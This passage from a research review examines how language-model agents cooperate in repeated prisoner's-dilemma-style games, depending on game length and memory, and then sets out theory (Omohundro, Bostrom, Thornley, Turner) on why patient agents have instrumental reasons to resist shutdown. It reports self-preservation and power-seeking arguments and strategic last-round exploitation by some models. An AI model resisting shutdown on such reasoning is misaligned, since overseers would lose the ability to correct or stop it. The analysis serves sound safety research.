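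The models' explanations support this difference. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. In the shortest matches, Gemini's mentioned the length of the game 99 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for OpenAI's. In the one sampled case where Gemini considered the length and still cooperated, it had miscalculated, expecting four rounds on average when the true figure was 1.33. This suggests that its estimate of the length affected its choice, though one case is weak evidence.

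The remaining two tournaments both had a 10 per cent chance of ending. One kept reintroducing a player that moved at random, and the language models cooperated 84 to 87 per cent of the time. The other consisted mostly of language models, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as a third model, and they cooperated 93 to 96 per cent of the time. The models still differed in how often they cooperated again after a partner had exploited them. Claude did so 63 per cent of the time, OpenAI's model 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent.

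Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, using small models that their developers have since replaced. The 96 per cent figure is based on only 194 decisions. The difference between 2 and 96 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but Payne and Alloui-Cros tested only three match lengths, too few to show where Gemini switches from cooperation to defection.

### A known last round

A more demanding test is to tell the agent that no rounds remain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports such a test of 25 models from seven developers, in 51,906 trials of 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the total number of rounds and the current one, and labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

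Across the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated at the start and end of ten-round games, and how they responded to a partner's previous move.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
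| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso distinguishes three types:

- Terminal cooperators still cooperate in more than half of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 do this, at 56 to 59 per cent.
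- Strategic exploiters cooperate in more than half of ninth rounds but in fewer than a tenth of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example.
- Unconditional defectors cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time in every round. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash belong here.

Many models fall in between. GPT-4.1 narrowly misses the definition of a strategic exploiter, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly halves its cooperation in the last round. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

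Gemini 3 Pro did not cooperate in the last round of any of its 61 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best way to play against a partner that is sure to play tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. This earns 32 points, while defecting in the last two rounds earns 30. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the calculated imitation of tit-for-tat in the theory of Kreps and colleagues.

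The Claude models in the first group come close to playing tit-for-tat. Opus 4.6 nearly always repaid cooperation and rarely forgave defection, so the 57 per cent probably reflects how many of its partners were still cooperating near the end. Such a model reciprocates regardless of the future, but it doesn't cooperate unconditionally. This can also make other agents cooperate, because a calculating supplier that thinks the buyer may run on such a model has the kind of doubt about its partner that sustains cooperation in the theory of Kreps and colleagues.

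Claude's explanations mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, which fits the idea that the model treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself. Affonso concedes that the models may instead not apply the argument from the last round. Either way, the approaching end of the game didn't stop them from cooperating. But the evidence on individual models is limited. The nine most capable models played each set-up once, and only against fixed strategies, so the last-round figure for Opus 4.6 comes from 72 games, in 41 of which it cooperated. The rates also pool all ten cooperation games, some of which don't reward defection as simply as the prisoner's dilemma does.

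### Changes from one model to the next

Cooperation rates can change quickly as a developer releases new models. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation in Affonso's games fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 for Gemini 2.5 and 57 for Gemini 3.

These trends are not steady. Among the larger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 54 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23 per cent and GPT-5.4 48 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 per cent of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36 per cent.

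Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or its ability to reason at length. The four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with extra reasoning and 39.8 per cent without it. This suggests that the habit comes from training, though comparing finished models can't show which part of training produces it.

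Some of the gap between the small and large Claude models may come from their partners. Haiku's partners, which included other language models as well as fixed strategies, defected in about half of all rounds, compared with 28 per cent for Opus 4.6's partners. If Haiku responded to Opus's partners as it did to its own, it would cooperate about 51 per cent of the time.

### Other tests of the horizon

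Zheng and colleagues come closest to varying only the continuation probability. With their payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile at a continuation probability of 0.75 but not at 0.5. People in Dal Bó's original experiment cooperated more at the higher probability, but the six models' average cooperation rate stayed at 38 per cent.

The models behind this average behaved very differently. In games that might continue, Claude 3.5 cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time at every probability of continuation, including zero. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated more than 9 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's cooperation rate varied but did not rise consistently with the probability. It was 31 per cent at zero, 48 per cent at 0.5 and 37 per cent at 0.75.

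Other studies support this. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that repeating a game sustains it about equally well whatever the continuation probability. According to Anwar and Georgalos in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Kasberger and colleagues found that two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated often and hardly responded to the continuation probability or to the reward for cooperating.

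GPT-4 did not respond to the continuation probability either, according to Anwar and Georgalos's account of Akata and colleagues' *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025). It also tended not to forgive a partner after even one defection. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, reports that the models in Akata and colleagues' work did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination, such as the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Coordination matters in long relationships because patient players have to settle on one of many possible arrangements.

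*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. In its helping game, which resembles Nowak and Sigmund's, no two agents meet twice, so only reputation can reward a helper. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially reasoning models. Models built for ordinary chat often helped when it wasn't in their interest. When agents had no way to tell others how another agent had behaved, GPT-4o mini still helped 36 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

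Part of the disagreement may come from how much the studies changed the chance or weight of future rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly when the continuation probability fell from 0.75 to 0.25, and Zhu and colleagues also compared very different discount factors. Smaller changes, such as from 0.5 to 0.75, had little effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 cooperated every time even when there was no chance of another round.

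Newer models also need to be tested in games that are likely to end soon. Anwar and Georgalos had people play GPT-5.2 in games with a continuation probability of 0.8. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, rarely defected first, and mostly played like tit-for-tat. With their payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium at any continuation probability above 0.35, so an agent that calculates future payoffs and one that reciprocates out of habit could both have played this way.

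### Changing partners

Another way to remove an agent's future with its partner is to give it a new partner every round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. Over 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing.

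Most of the models showed no such fall. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent in both. Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Llama cooperated somewhat more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

This may not be habit, because Gao and Raffo changed several things at once. With changing partners, the model saw no record of its partner's past behavior, and the partner had no memory. The prompt for fixed partners also described the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". The models had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to work out what the change of partners meant. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two Llama models tested without reasoning were similarly rigid, cooperating in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma however much history they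 saw.

### Wording, instructions and familiarity

Small changes in wording can affect cooperation more than how long the game is expected to last. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game of exactly one round. Yet the models cooperated 33 per cent of the time when the prompt gave a continuation probability of zero, and 16 per cent when it gave a fixed length of one round. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 100 and 37.5 per cent. People behaved almost identically in the two versions. The models seem to have responded to the mention of continuing without accounting for the probability being zero.

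The effect of wording also differs between models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reworded a bluffing game and found that GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 per cent to at least 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun were correcting their own earlier results, and their mistakes show how easily software can make a model appear to have a habit it lacks. A limit on the length of answers had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had filled the gaps with fixed moves. They had also judged play in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma by the theory for games of known length, although the models were never told the length. The models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through the final round, but this is little evidence about foresight because they didn't know which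 round was the last. Affonso's study avoids both problems, since the models are told the length and answers that the software can't read are excluded.

Another difficulty is that Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gao and Raffo, and Zhu and colleagues all told their models to maximise their own points. A model that defects in a short game may therefore just be following instructions, and it might behave differently if an operator asked it to keep suppliers happy. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in very short matches is stronger evidence of a habit because it went against the instruction. Affonso planned to vary the models' goals but didn't do so at scale.

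The models were also trained on writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because Gemini and OpenAI's model were presumably trained on the same literature and played very differently. This rules out the models all repeating one memorized answer, but each may have learned a different lesson from that literature. A model that recalls the success of tit-for-tat will tend to cooperate, and one that recalls the textbook argument about the last round will defect at the end. In the one sampled case where Gemini considered the length of a very short match and cooperated, it cited tit-for-tat as a proven strategy.

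Neutral labels only partly disguise the game, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are well known. A better test would change the payoffs so that cooperation requires a different δ, as Dal Bó did with people, and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### If cooperation is a trained disposition

The evidence suggests that the answer depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated partly because of the future. The larger Claude models mostly reciprocated whether or not there was a future, and GPT-5 Nano defected either way.

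The trade-off between cooperation and self-preservation is weaker for agents that are disposed to cooperate. A developer could give such an agent only short-term goals, so that it has little to lose by being shut down, and still expect it to treat its partners well. Announcing its retirement date would also do less harm, because it would probably honour its last order if the supplier had honoured the one before. An agent that defects by habit may still defect even if it has a long future.

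A disposition to cooperate is less secure than an incentive in one respect, because the next version of the model may not have it. Competition can also remove it. When matches were very short, Payne and Alloui-Cros's selection rule eliminated OpenAI's cooperative model, although it scored 2.17 points per move and Gemini scored 2.21. When matches were long, the same model gained a copy and Gemini did not. If operators choose models by their earnings, the length of relationships will affect which dispositions survive, even among agents that never think about the future.

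Strategic cooperation does not always require a persistent agent either. In these experiments, a whole match usually took place within one episode, and the model carried nothing over to the next. Gemini 3 Pro could plan for round ten because round ten was part of its current task. An AI buyer that negotiates with a supplier over 40 messages in one afternoon can plan ahead in the same way without having any stake in what happens after the conversation. To cooperate, it needs goals that outlast the episode, or a disposition to cooperate, only when the supplier can't reward or punish it until the conversation has ended.

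## What longer memory does to cooperation

A buyer with no record of past orders cannot reward or punish a supplier for how it filled them. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as always cooperating or cooperating at random.

Remembering one round solves this problem, since tit-for-tat needs no more. Whether remembering ten or eighty rounds helps further is less obvious. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) proved that some strategies sustain full cooperation whatever the length of memory. They also proved that if the supplier reacts only to the buyer's last *n* moves, the buyer gains nothing by remembering more than *n* rounds. For example, if the supplier considers only the last two orders, a buyer that remembers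 a year of orders can do no better than one that remembers two.

In theory, an agent with a longer memory can also respond more mildly to each defection it remembers and still deter cheating. Suppose cooperating takes *c* points from a player and gives the other player *b* points, and that a player with a record of the last *n* rounds cooperates less often the more defections the record contains. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that this deters cheating if each defection on record lowers the probability of cooperation by at least *c*/(*nb*). With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, a player with a one-round record must lower its probability of cooperating to two-thirds for one round after a defection. A player with a forty-round record need only lower it to 99.2 per cent, but for forty rounds. In both cases, the cheat saves 1 point by defecting and later loses 1 point on average.

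This evidence gives no reason to expect harm from a long record. In Glynatsi and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, cooperation increased when strategies were based on two or three previous rounds instead of one. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* likewise found more cooperation among players with perfect memory of their payoffs than among those with limited memory.

### One lost payment

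Longer memory harms cooperation when an agent reacts to a long record as sharply as to a short one. Suppose the buyer and supplier have cooperated for months when the bank loses a payment. The supplier ships rejects for as long as its record contains an unpaid order. If the buyer keeps paying in full until the lost payment drops out of the record, it earns 0 points in each of those rounds and 3 in every round after them. If it retaliates instead, both sides defect from then on and it earns 1 point a round.

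At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 10 points. If the supplier's record covers two rounds, making amends is worth 0.9² × 30, or 24.3 points, so the buyer accepts two bad shipments and the relationship recovers. If the record covers forty rounds, making amends is worth only about 0.4 points. The buyer then retaliates, which adds new defections to the record, so a single bank error ends the relationship.

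With these payoffs, the buyer should make amends only if the record covers ten rounds or fewer. At δ = 0.99, the limit rises to 109 rounds. Under a strict rule, then, the buyer must be more patient for reconciliation to be worthwhile when the record is longer.

Even with a short record, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other indefinitely after one mistake. Generous tit-for-tat, one of the standard strategies in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, forgives a defection 10 per cent of the time, which ends the cycle after ten rounds on average. Recovery is faster with win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if it earned a high payoff and switches if it didn't. After the lost payment, the buyer has earned 5 and defects again, while the supplier has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the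 mistake. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, this rule is stable if both players move at the same time, errors are rare and cooperation brings a large enough benefit.

### Eighty rounds of history

*The Memory Curse*, from May 2026, is the main experiment on how language models use longer records. Two or three copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied the history length, the number of past rounds that the prompt displayed, from 0 to 80. Every prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, told the model to maximise its long-run total and asked it to reason briefly before choosing. Seven open-weight models played four games, with three runs at each history length:

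- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0. Grim trigger requires a δ of 1/2, far below 0.99.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half before all three share it equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Cooperating means claiming 5.
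- In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays each player 10 and mutual defection 4, while cheating a cooperator can pay 20.

With no history, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2.7 per cent for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 81.7 per cent for Mistral-7B, and no model exceeded 15 per cent in the trust game. With one round of history visible, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected from the theory of reciprocity. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

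| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
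| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers count 18 combinations in which a longer history reduced cooperation. Some of these declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 37.8 per cent with two rounds visible to 34.8 per cent with eighty. The results also varied widely between runs. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the public goods game averaged 45.8 per cent with eighty rounds visible, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

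The other ten combinations are those that the researchers describe as staying at 95 per cent or more once the models had some history:

- Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the prisoner's dilemma
- Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen in the public goods game
- Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout in the traveler's dilemma
- Qwen in the trust game

Qwen and Llama-4-Scout were less steady than the description implies. Qwen dipped to 90.2 per cent in the trust game with ten rounds visible, and Llama-4-Scout almost never cooperated in the traveler's dilemma with just one round visible. No model is reliably immune to the effect of longer memory, either. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in one game and almost stopped cooperating in another.

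Samples of the models' written reasoning resemble the feud over the lost payment. In the trust game with two rounds visible, Gemma responded to a defection by cooperating to break the pattern. With eighty visible, it wrote in round 256 that its partner kept defecting and that it would keep defecting too. GPT-OSS-20B, with twenty rounds visible in the public goods game, planned to contribute only after both other players had contributed together, so if all three copies follow that rule, none of them will start contributing.

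### What causes the decline

The length of the prompt, which might confuse a model, cannot by itself explain the decline in cooperation. In the trust game, the researchers kept eighty rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, from 9.5 to 84 for Gemma and from 3.4 to 36.3 for GPT-OSS-20B.

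However, the invented rounds both hide old defections and make the partner look reliable. With an ordinary two-round record, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 50.8 per cent of the time, so hiding the old rounds accounts for about half of its improvement. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time when the invented history was entirely cooperative, and 3.1 per cent when it mixed full cooperation with full defection. The experiment shows that models respond to the content of the record. Falsifying the record would be a reckless remedy, since a buyer with a false record would go on trusting a supplier that cheats.

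To test whether a long record affects the agent that reads it, one version of the trust game showed one copy of a model two rounds of history and showed its partner eighty. For all five models in this test, the copy with the longer record cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both copies had played the same game, so the difference came from how much of the history each could see.

The public goods results were less uniform. In groups of GPT-OSS-20B, cooperation was 47.4 per cent when every copy had a short record, 28.2 when one had a long record and 15.9 when two did. This fits the paper's claim that one agent with a long memory can spread distrust through a group. The Llama-4-Scout results contradict that claim, because its mixed groups cooperated about 89 and 90 per cent of the time, more than groups in which every copy had a short record (82.6) or a long one (45.8).

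Written reasoning makes the decline worse in some cases. With eighty rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time in the trust game when it reasoned in writing, and 100 per cent when it had to give its move without explanation. The researchers highlight the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, which exaggerates the typical effect. In the public goods game at the same length, Gemma cooperated 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and 0 per cent without it. The decline also doesn't require written reasoning, since GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent between two and eighty rounds without it.

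The last test examined the words the models used in their reasoning. With eighty rounds visible, forward-looking words made up 50 per cent of the relevant vocabulary in the ten steady combinations and 34 per cent in the others. Words about betrayal and risk were hardly more common with long records than with short ones, while words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer. This is only a correlation. A model whose partner has defected for fifty rounds has little mutual benefit to write about, so the defection may explain the wording rather than the reverse.

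The researchers therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With eighty rounds visible, the retrained model cooperated 99.9 per cent of the time in that game, up from 50.3. It also reached 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game and 95.9 per cent in the traveler's dilemma, although its training included no examples from these games. Training can evidently remove the decline, but 98 per cent of the reasoning samples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Pairing it with a partner that always defects would test this, because an agent that looks ahead should eventually stop cooperating.

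Much of the problem may also begin in training. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of open-weight models at three stages: after training on raw text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third, averaged over six games. At the first stage, cooperation rose in five of the seven families. The families used different training recipes, so the comparison can't show which examples or rewards are responsible.

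### What people do with a longer record

People also cooperate most when they see a short record of past rounds, at least within a narrow range. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students at Beijing Normal University played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Partners changed every round and stayed anonymous, so the only history a student could use was the on-screen record of the pair's last zero to four rounds together.

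Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent when the display showed nothing. Cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent, when the display showed two rounds, and significantly lower when it showed four. Ma and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A longer record of unbroken cooperation made students less likely to break it. But defections influenced students more than cooperative moves did, and students who saw only one round were more likely to resume cooperation after mutual defection than those who saw more.

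*The Memory Curse* cites this experiment as evidence that an excessively long memory makes people hold grudges. But four rounds is not a long memory, and cooperation among people who could see four rounds still ended above 50 per cent. By comparison, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 36.2 per cent with five rounds visible. The human results support the idea that bad memories weigh more than good ones, but they can't show what people would do if they could see eighty rounds.

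### Forgetting and forgiving

If seeing old defections makes a model less cooperative, one remedy is to stop showing them to it. *The Memory Curse* suggests that later work study selective forgetting and summarising. Dropping the oldest rounds need not weaken deterrence, since tit-for-tat uses only the latest one. Forgetting recent rounds at random is riskier. In the simulations in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat players lost their dominance once they sometimes forgot a partner's last move. In an experiment described in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, people made many errors in recalling even each partner's last action, and the paper warns that an error-prone memory encourages cheating.

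A fixed window also drops events by age, regardless of how serious they were. If a supplier sees only the last two orders, it will treat a buyer that stole a huge shipment as a good customer after two honest orders. A selective rule could drop an old late payment and keep the theft, if the operator can tell them apart.

Summaries of past play have shown little effect on cooperation so far. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They presented the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points and had no statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewording the description of GPT-5.2's character, by comparison, shifted its cooperation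 by 75.2 points. But the summaries accompanied the full record instead of replacing it, and a ten-round game has little old history to forget.

A model can also return to cooperation while still remembering a defection. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) made an agent's opponent defect in round 6 and act generously in round 7. The agent retaliated, then cooperated again after the generous move. One demonstration is weak evidence of how often models forgive, and this opponent made amends immediately. Two copies of the same model that were retaliating against each other would recover this way only if one of them made a generous move first.

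### Memory without a future

Every agent in *The Memory Curse* had the same 99 per cent chance of another round and instruction to think of the long run. GPT-OSS-20B went from cooperating almost always to defecting most of the time when its record of past rounds grew and nothing else changed. A long horizon can make cooperation worthwhile, but an agent may still interpret its record in a way that leads it to defect.

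Liu and colleagues also varied the record of past rounds and the chance of another round separately, giving the fine-tuned models single decisions from the public goods game. When the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, showing the record reduced contributions by 16 percentage points at the second training stage and 22 at the third. When the prompt said the round was the last, showing the record still reduced them by 16 and 12 points. Since contributing in a last round never raises the contributor's own payoff, these models appear to react to the past regardless of any future benefit. However, the last-round effects differed greatly between model families, so the averages are uncertain.

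In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the record the same and changed only the prompt's description of the future. Telling models there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, rather than that this round was the last, made them about 15 percentage points more likely to show restraint in a game about a shared resource. In the public goods game, this change made almost no difference on average.

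Memory and planning horizon are therefore separate settings. In theory, shortening a patient agent's record of past dealings may help it forgive its suppliers, but it does not reduce what the agent would lose by being shut down.

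## Why patience gives an agent reasons to resist shutdown

An AI buyer whose goal is to keep a factory supplied all year has a reason to avoid being shut down in March, because it couldn't fill April's orders. This is true even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. Self-preservation is then an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew explains this to friends without trouble, but that adults at some of his lectures stood up and shouted at him. He had used the same robot in a 2008 talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), because a chess machine sounds harmless.

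Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the argument. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals. If staying switched on is one of those means, we can expect many capable agents to try to stay on, even if we don't know their final goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this argument treats two claims as one: that staying on would help many agents reach their goals, and that they will therefore try to stay on. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random, and found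 some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. But in Thorstad's reading, Gallow's work implies that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about what the agents want.

An agent with several goals will weigh avoiding shutdown against what it must give up to do so. How much it would give up depends on its patience.

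### The price a patient agent will pay

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can influence only the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks a step ahead and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

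According to the Second Theorem, a useful agent can hardly avoid such preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and have no gaps, it can be neutral between the two runs in at most six of these pairs.

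Tampering also has a cost, since an agent that spends an hour disabling a button doesn't spend that hour finding facts. One might hope that this cost would be enough to keep it from interfering. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests otherwise for an agent that meets these conditions:

- Option Set Independence: its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto Indifference: it is indifferent between two courses of events if it achieves its goal to the same extent at every step in both, and shutdown comes at the same step.
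- Completeness: it either prefers one of two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them, so that any small improvement to one would settle the choice.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and likewise when one of these preferences is indifference.
- Patience: in the case at hand, it would accept a loss now for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a gain now that costs it too much later.

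The buyer example illustrates the proof. Suppose the buyer expects to earn 3 points today and 3 tomorrow. It is patient enough to prefer 2 today and 5 tomorrow over this, and to turn down 4 today and 1 tomorrow. Now suppose it compares earning 3 points on both days with earning 3 today and then shutting down.

If the agent prefers to carry on, it must also prefer getting 2 points today and 5 later to getting 3 today and being shut down, so it would give up a point today to stay on. If it prefers the shutdown, it must also prefer getting 3 points today and being shut down to getting 4 today and 1 later, so it would give up a point today to be shut down. If it is indifferent, it would make either sacrifice. Completeness rules out any other possibility.

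The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a patient agent will resist shutdown or seek it. A buyer stuck in a contract that loses a point every round would give up points to end it, up to 9 of them at δ = 0.9. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an earlier design based on this idea, in which every reward is negative except in a "death" state, where it is zero. The agent heads for that state immediately, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

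Useful agents usually expect to achieve more by carrying on. In Thornley's main example, the fact-finding agent is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one more step in which it finds nothing. He thinks that even a low standard of usefulness requires the agent to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. It then also prefers finding none at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 at the first and then shutting down. So it would give up 50 facts, and all the resources it would have used to find them, to prevent the shutdown and find 101 facts later.

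An agent with a constant discount factor meets Thornley's low standard if its δ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. Grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5 in the buyer's dealings with its supplier. These thresholds are close only by coincidence, since each depends on the numbers in the example. Both are low, and at δ = 0.9 the agent would give up as many as 90 facts.

Thornley's steps are also very short, because each action begins a new one. An agent with no patience would consider only the immediate result of each action, and he expects it would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". So even an agent that starts afresh with every task must be patient within the task. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient a promising option, but an agent with any remaining patience would still be willing to give something up to survive.

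The theorem is only about the agent's preferences. If the agent had a way to affect the button, it would accept a certain sacrifice to do so. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models have preferences like these.

### Counting goals at different discount factors

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead examines what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The discount factor, γ, plays the same role as δ.

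They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do on average over many possible goals:

power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V* is the best total reward the agent can obtain from the state, and *R* is the reward of the state itself, which is subtracted because the agent is already there. The first factor keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

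Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. In their sense, most goals favour an action if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as oppose it.

Some of their results hold at every discount factor, but only in environments with strict symmetries, where the options that one action leaves open contain a copy of those that the other leaves open. Their result on shutdown applies to many more environments, but they prove it for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. A shutdown state is then just one of the states where the agent could end up, and under most goals it does better to end up in another. For the same reason, an optimal Pac-Man player would avoid immediate death under most goals, even if they are unrelated to the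 usual score.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms. It can stay in any of the rooms but not in the corridor. Shutdown, the corridor and each room have random rewards drawn from the same range. An impatient agent (γ = 0) compares only shutdown with the corridor, so shutdown is best for half of all goals. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops affecting the choice. The agent then compares shutdown with the nine rooms, and shutdown is best for only a tenth of goals.

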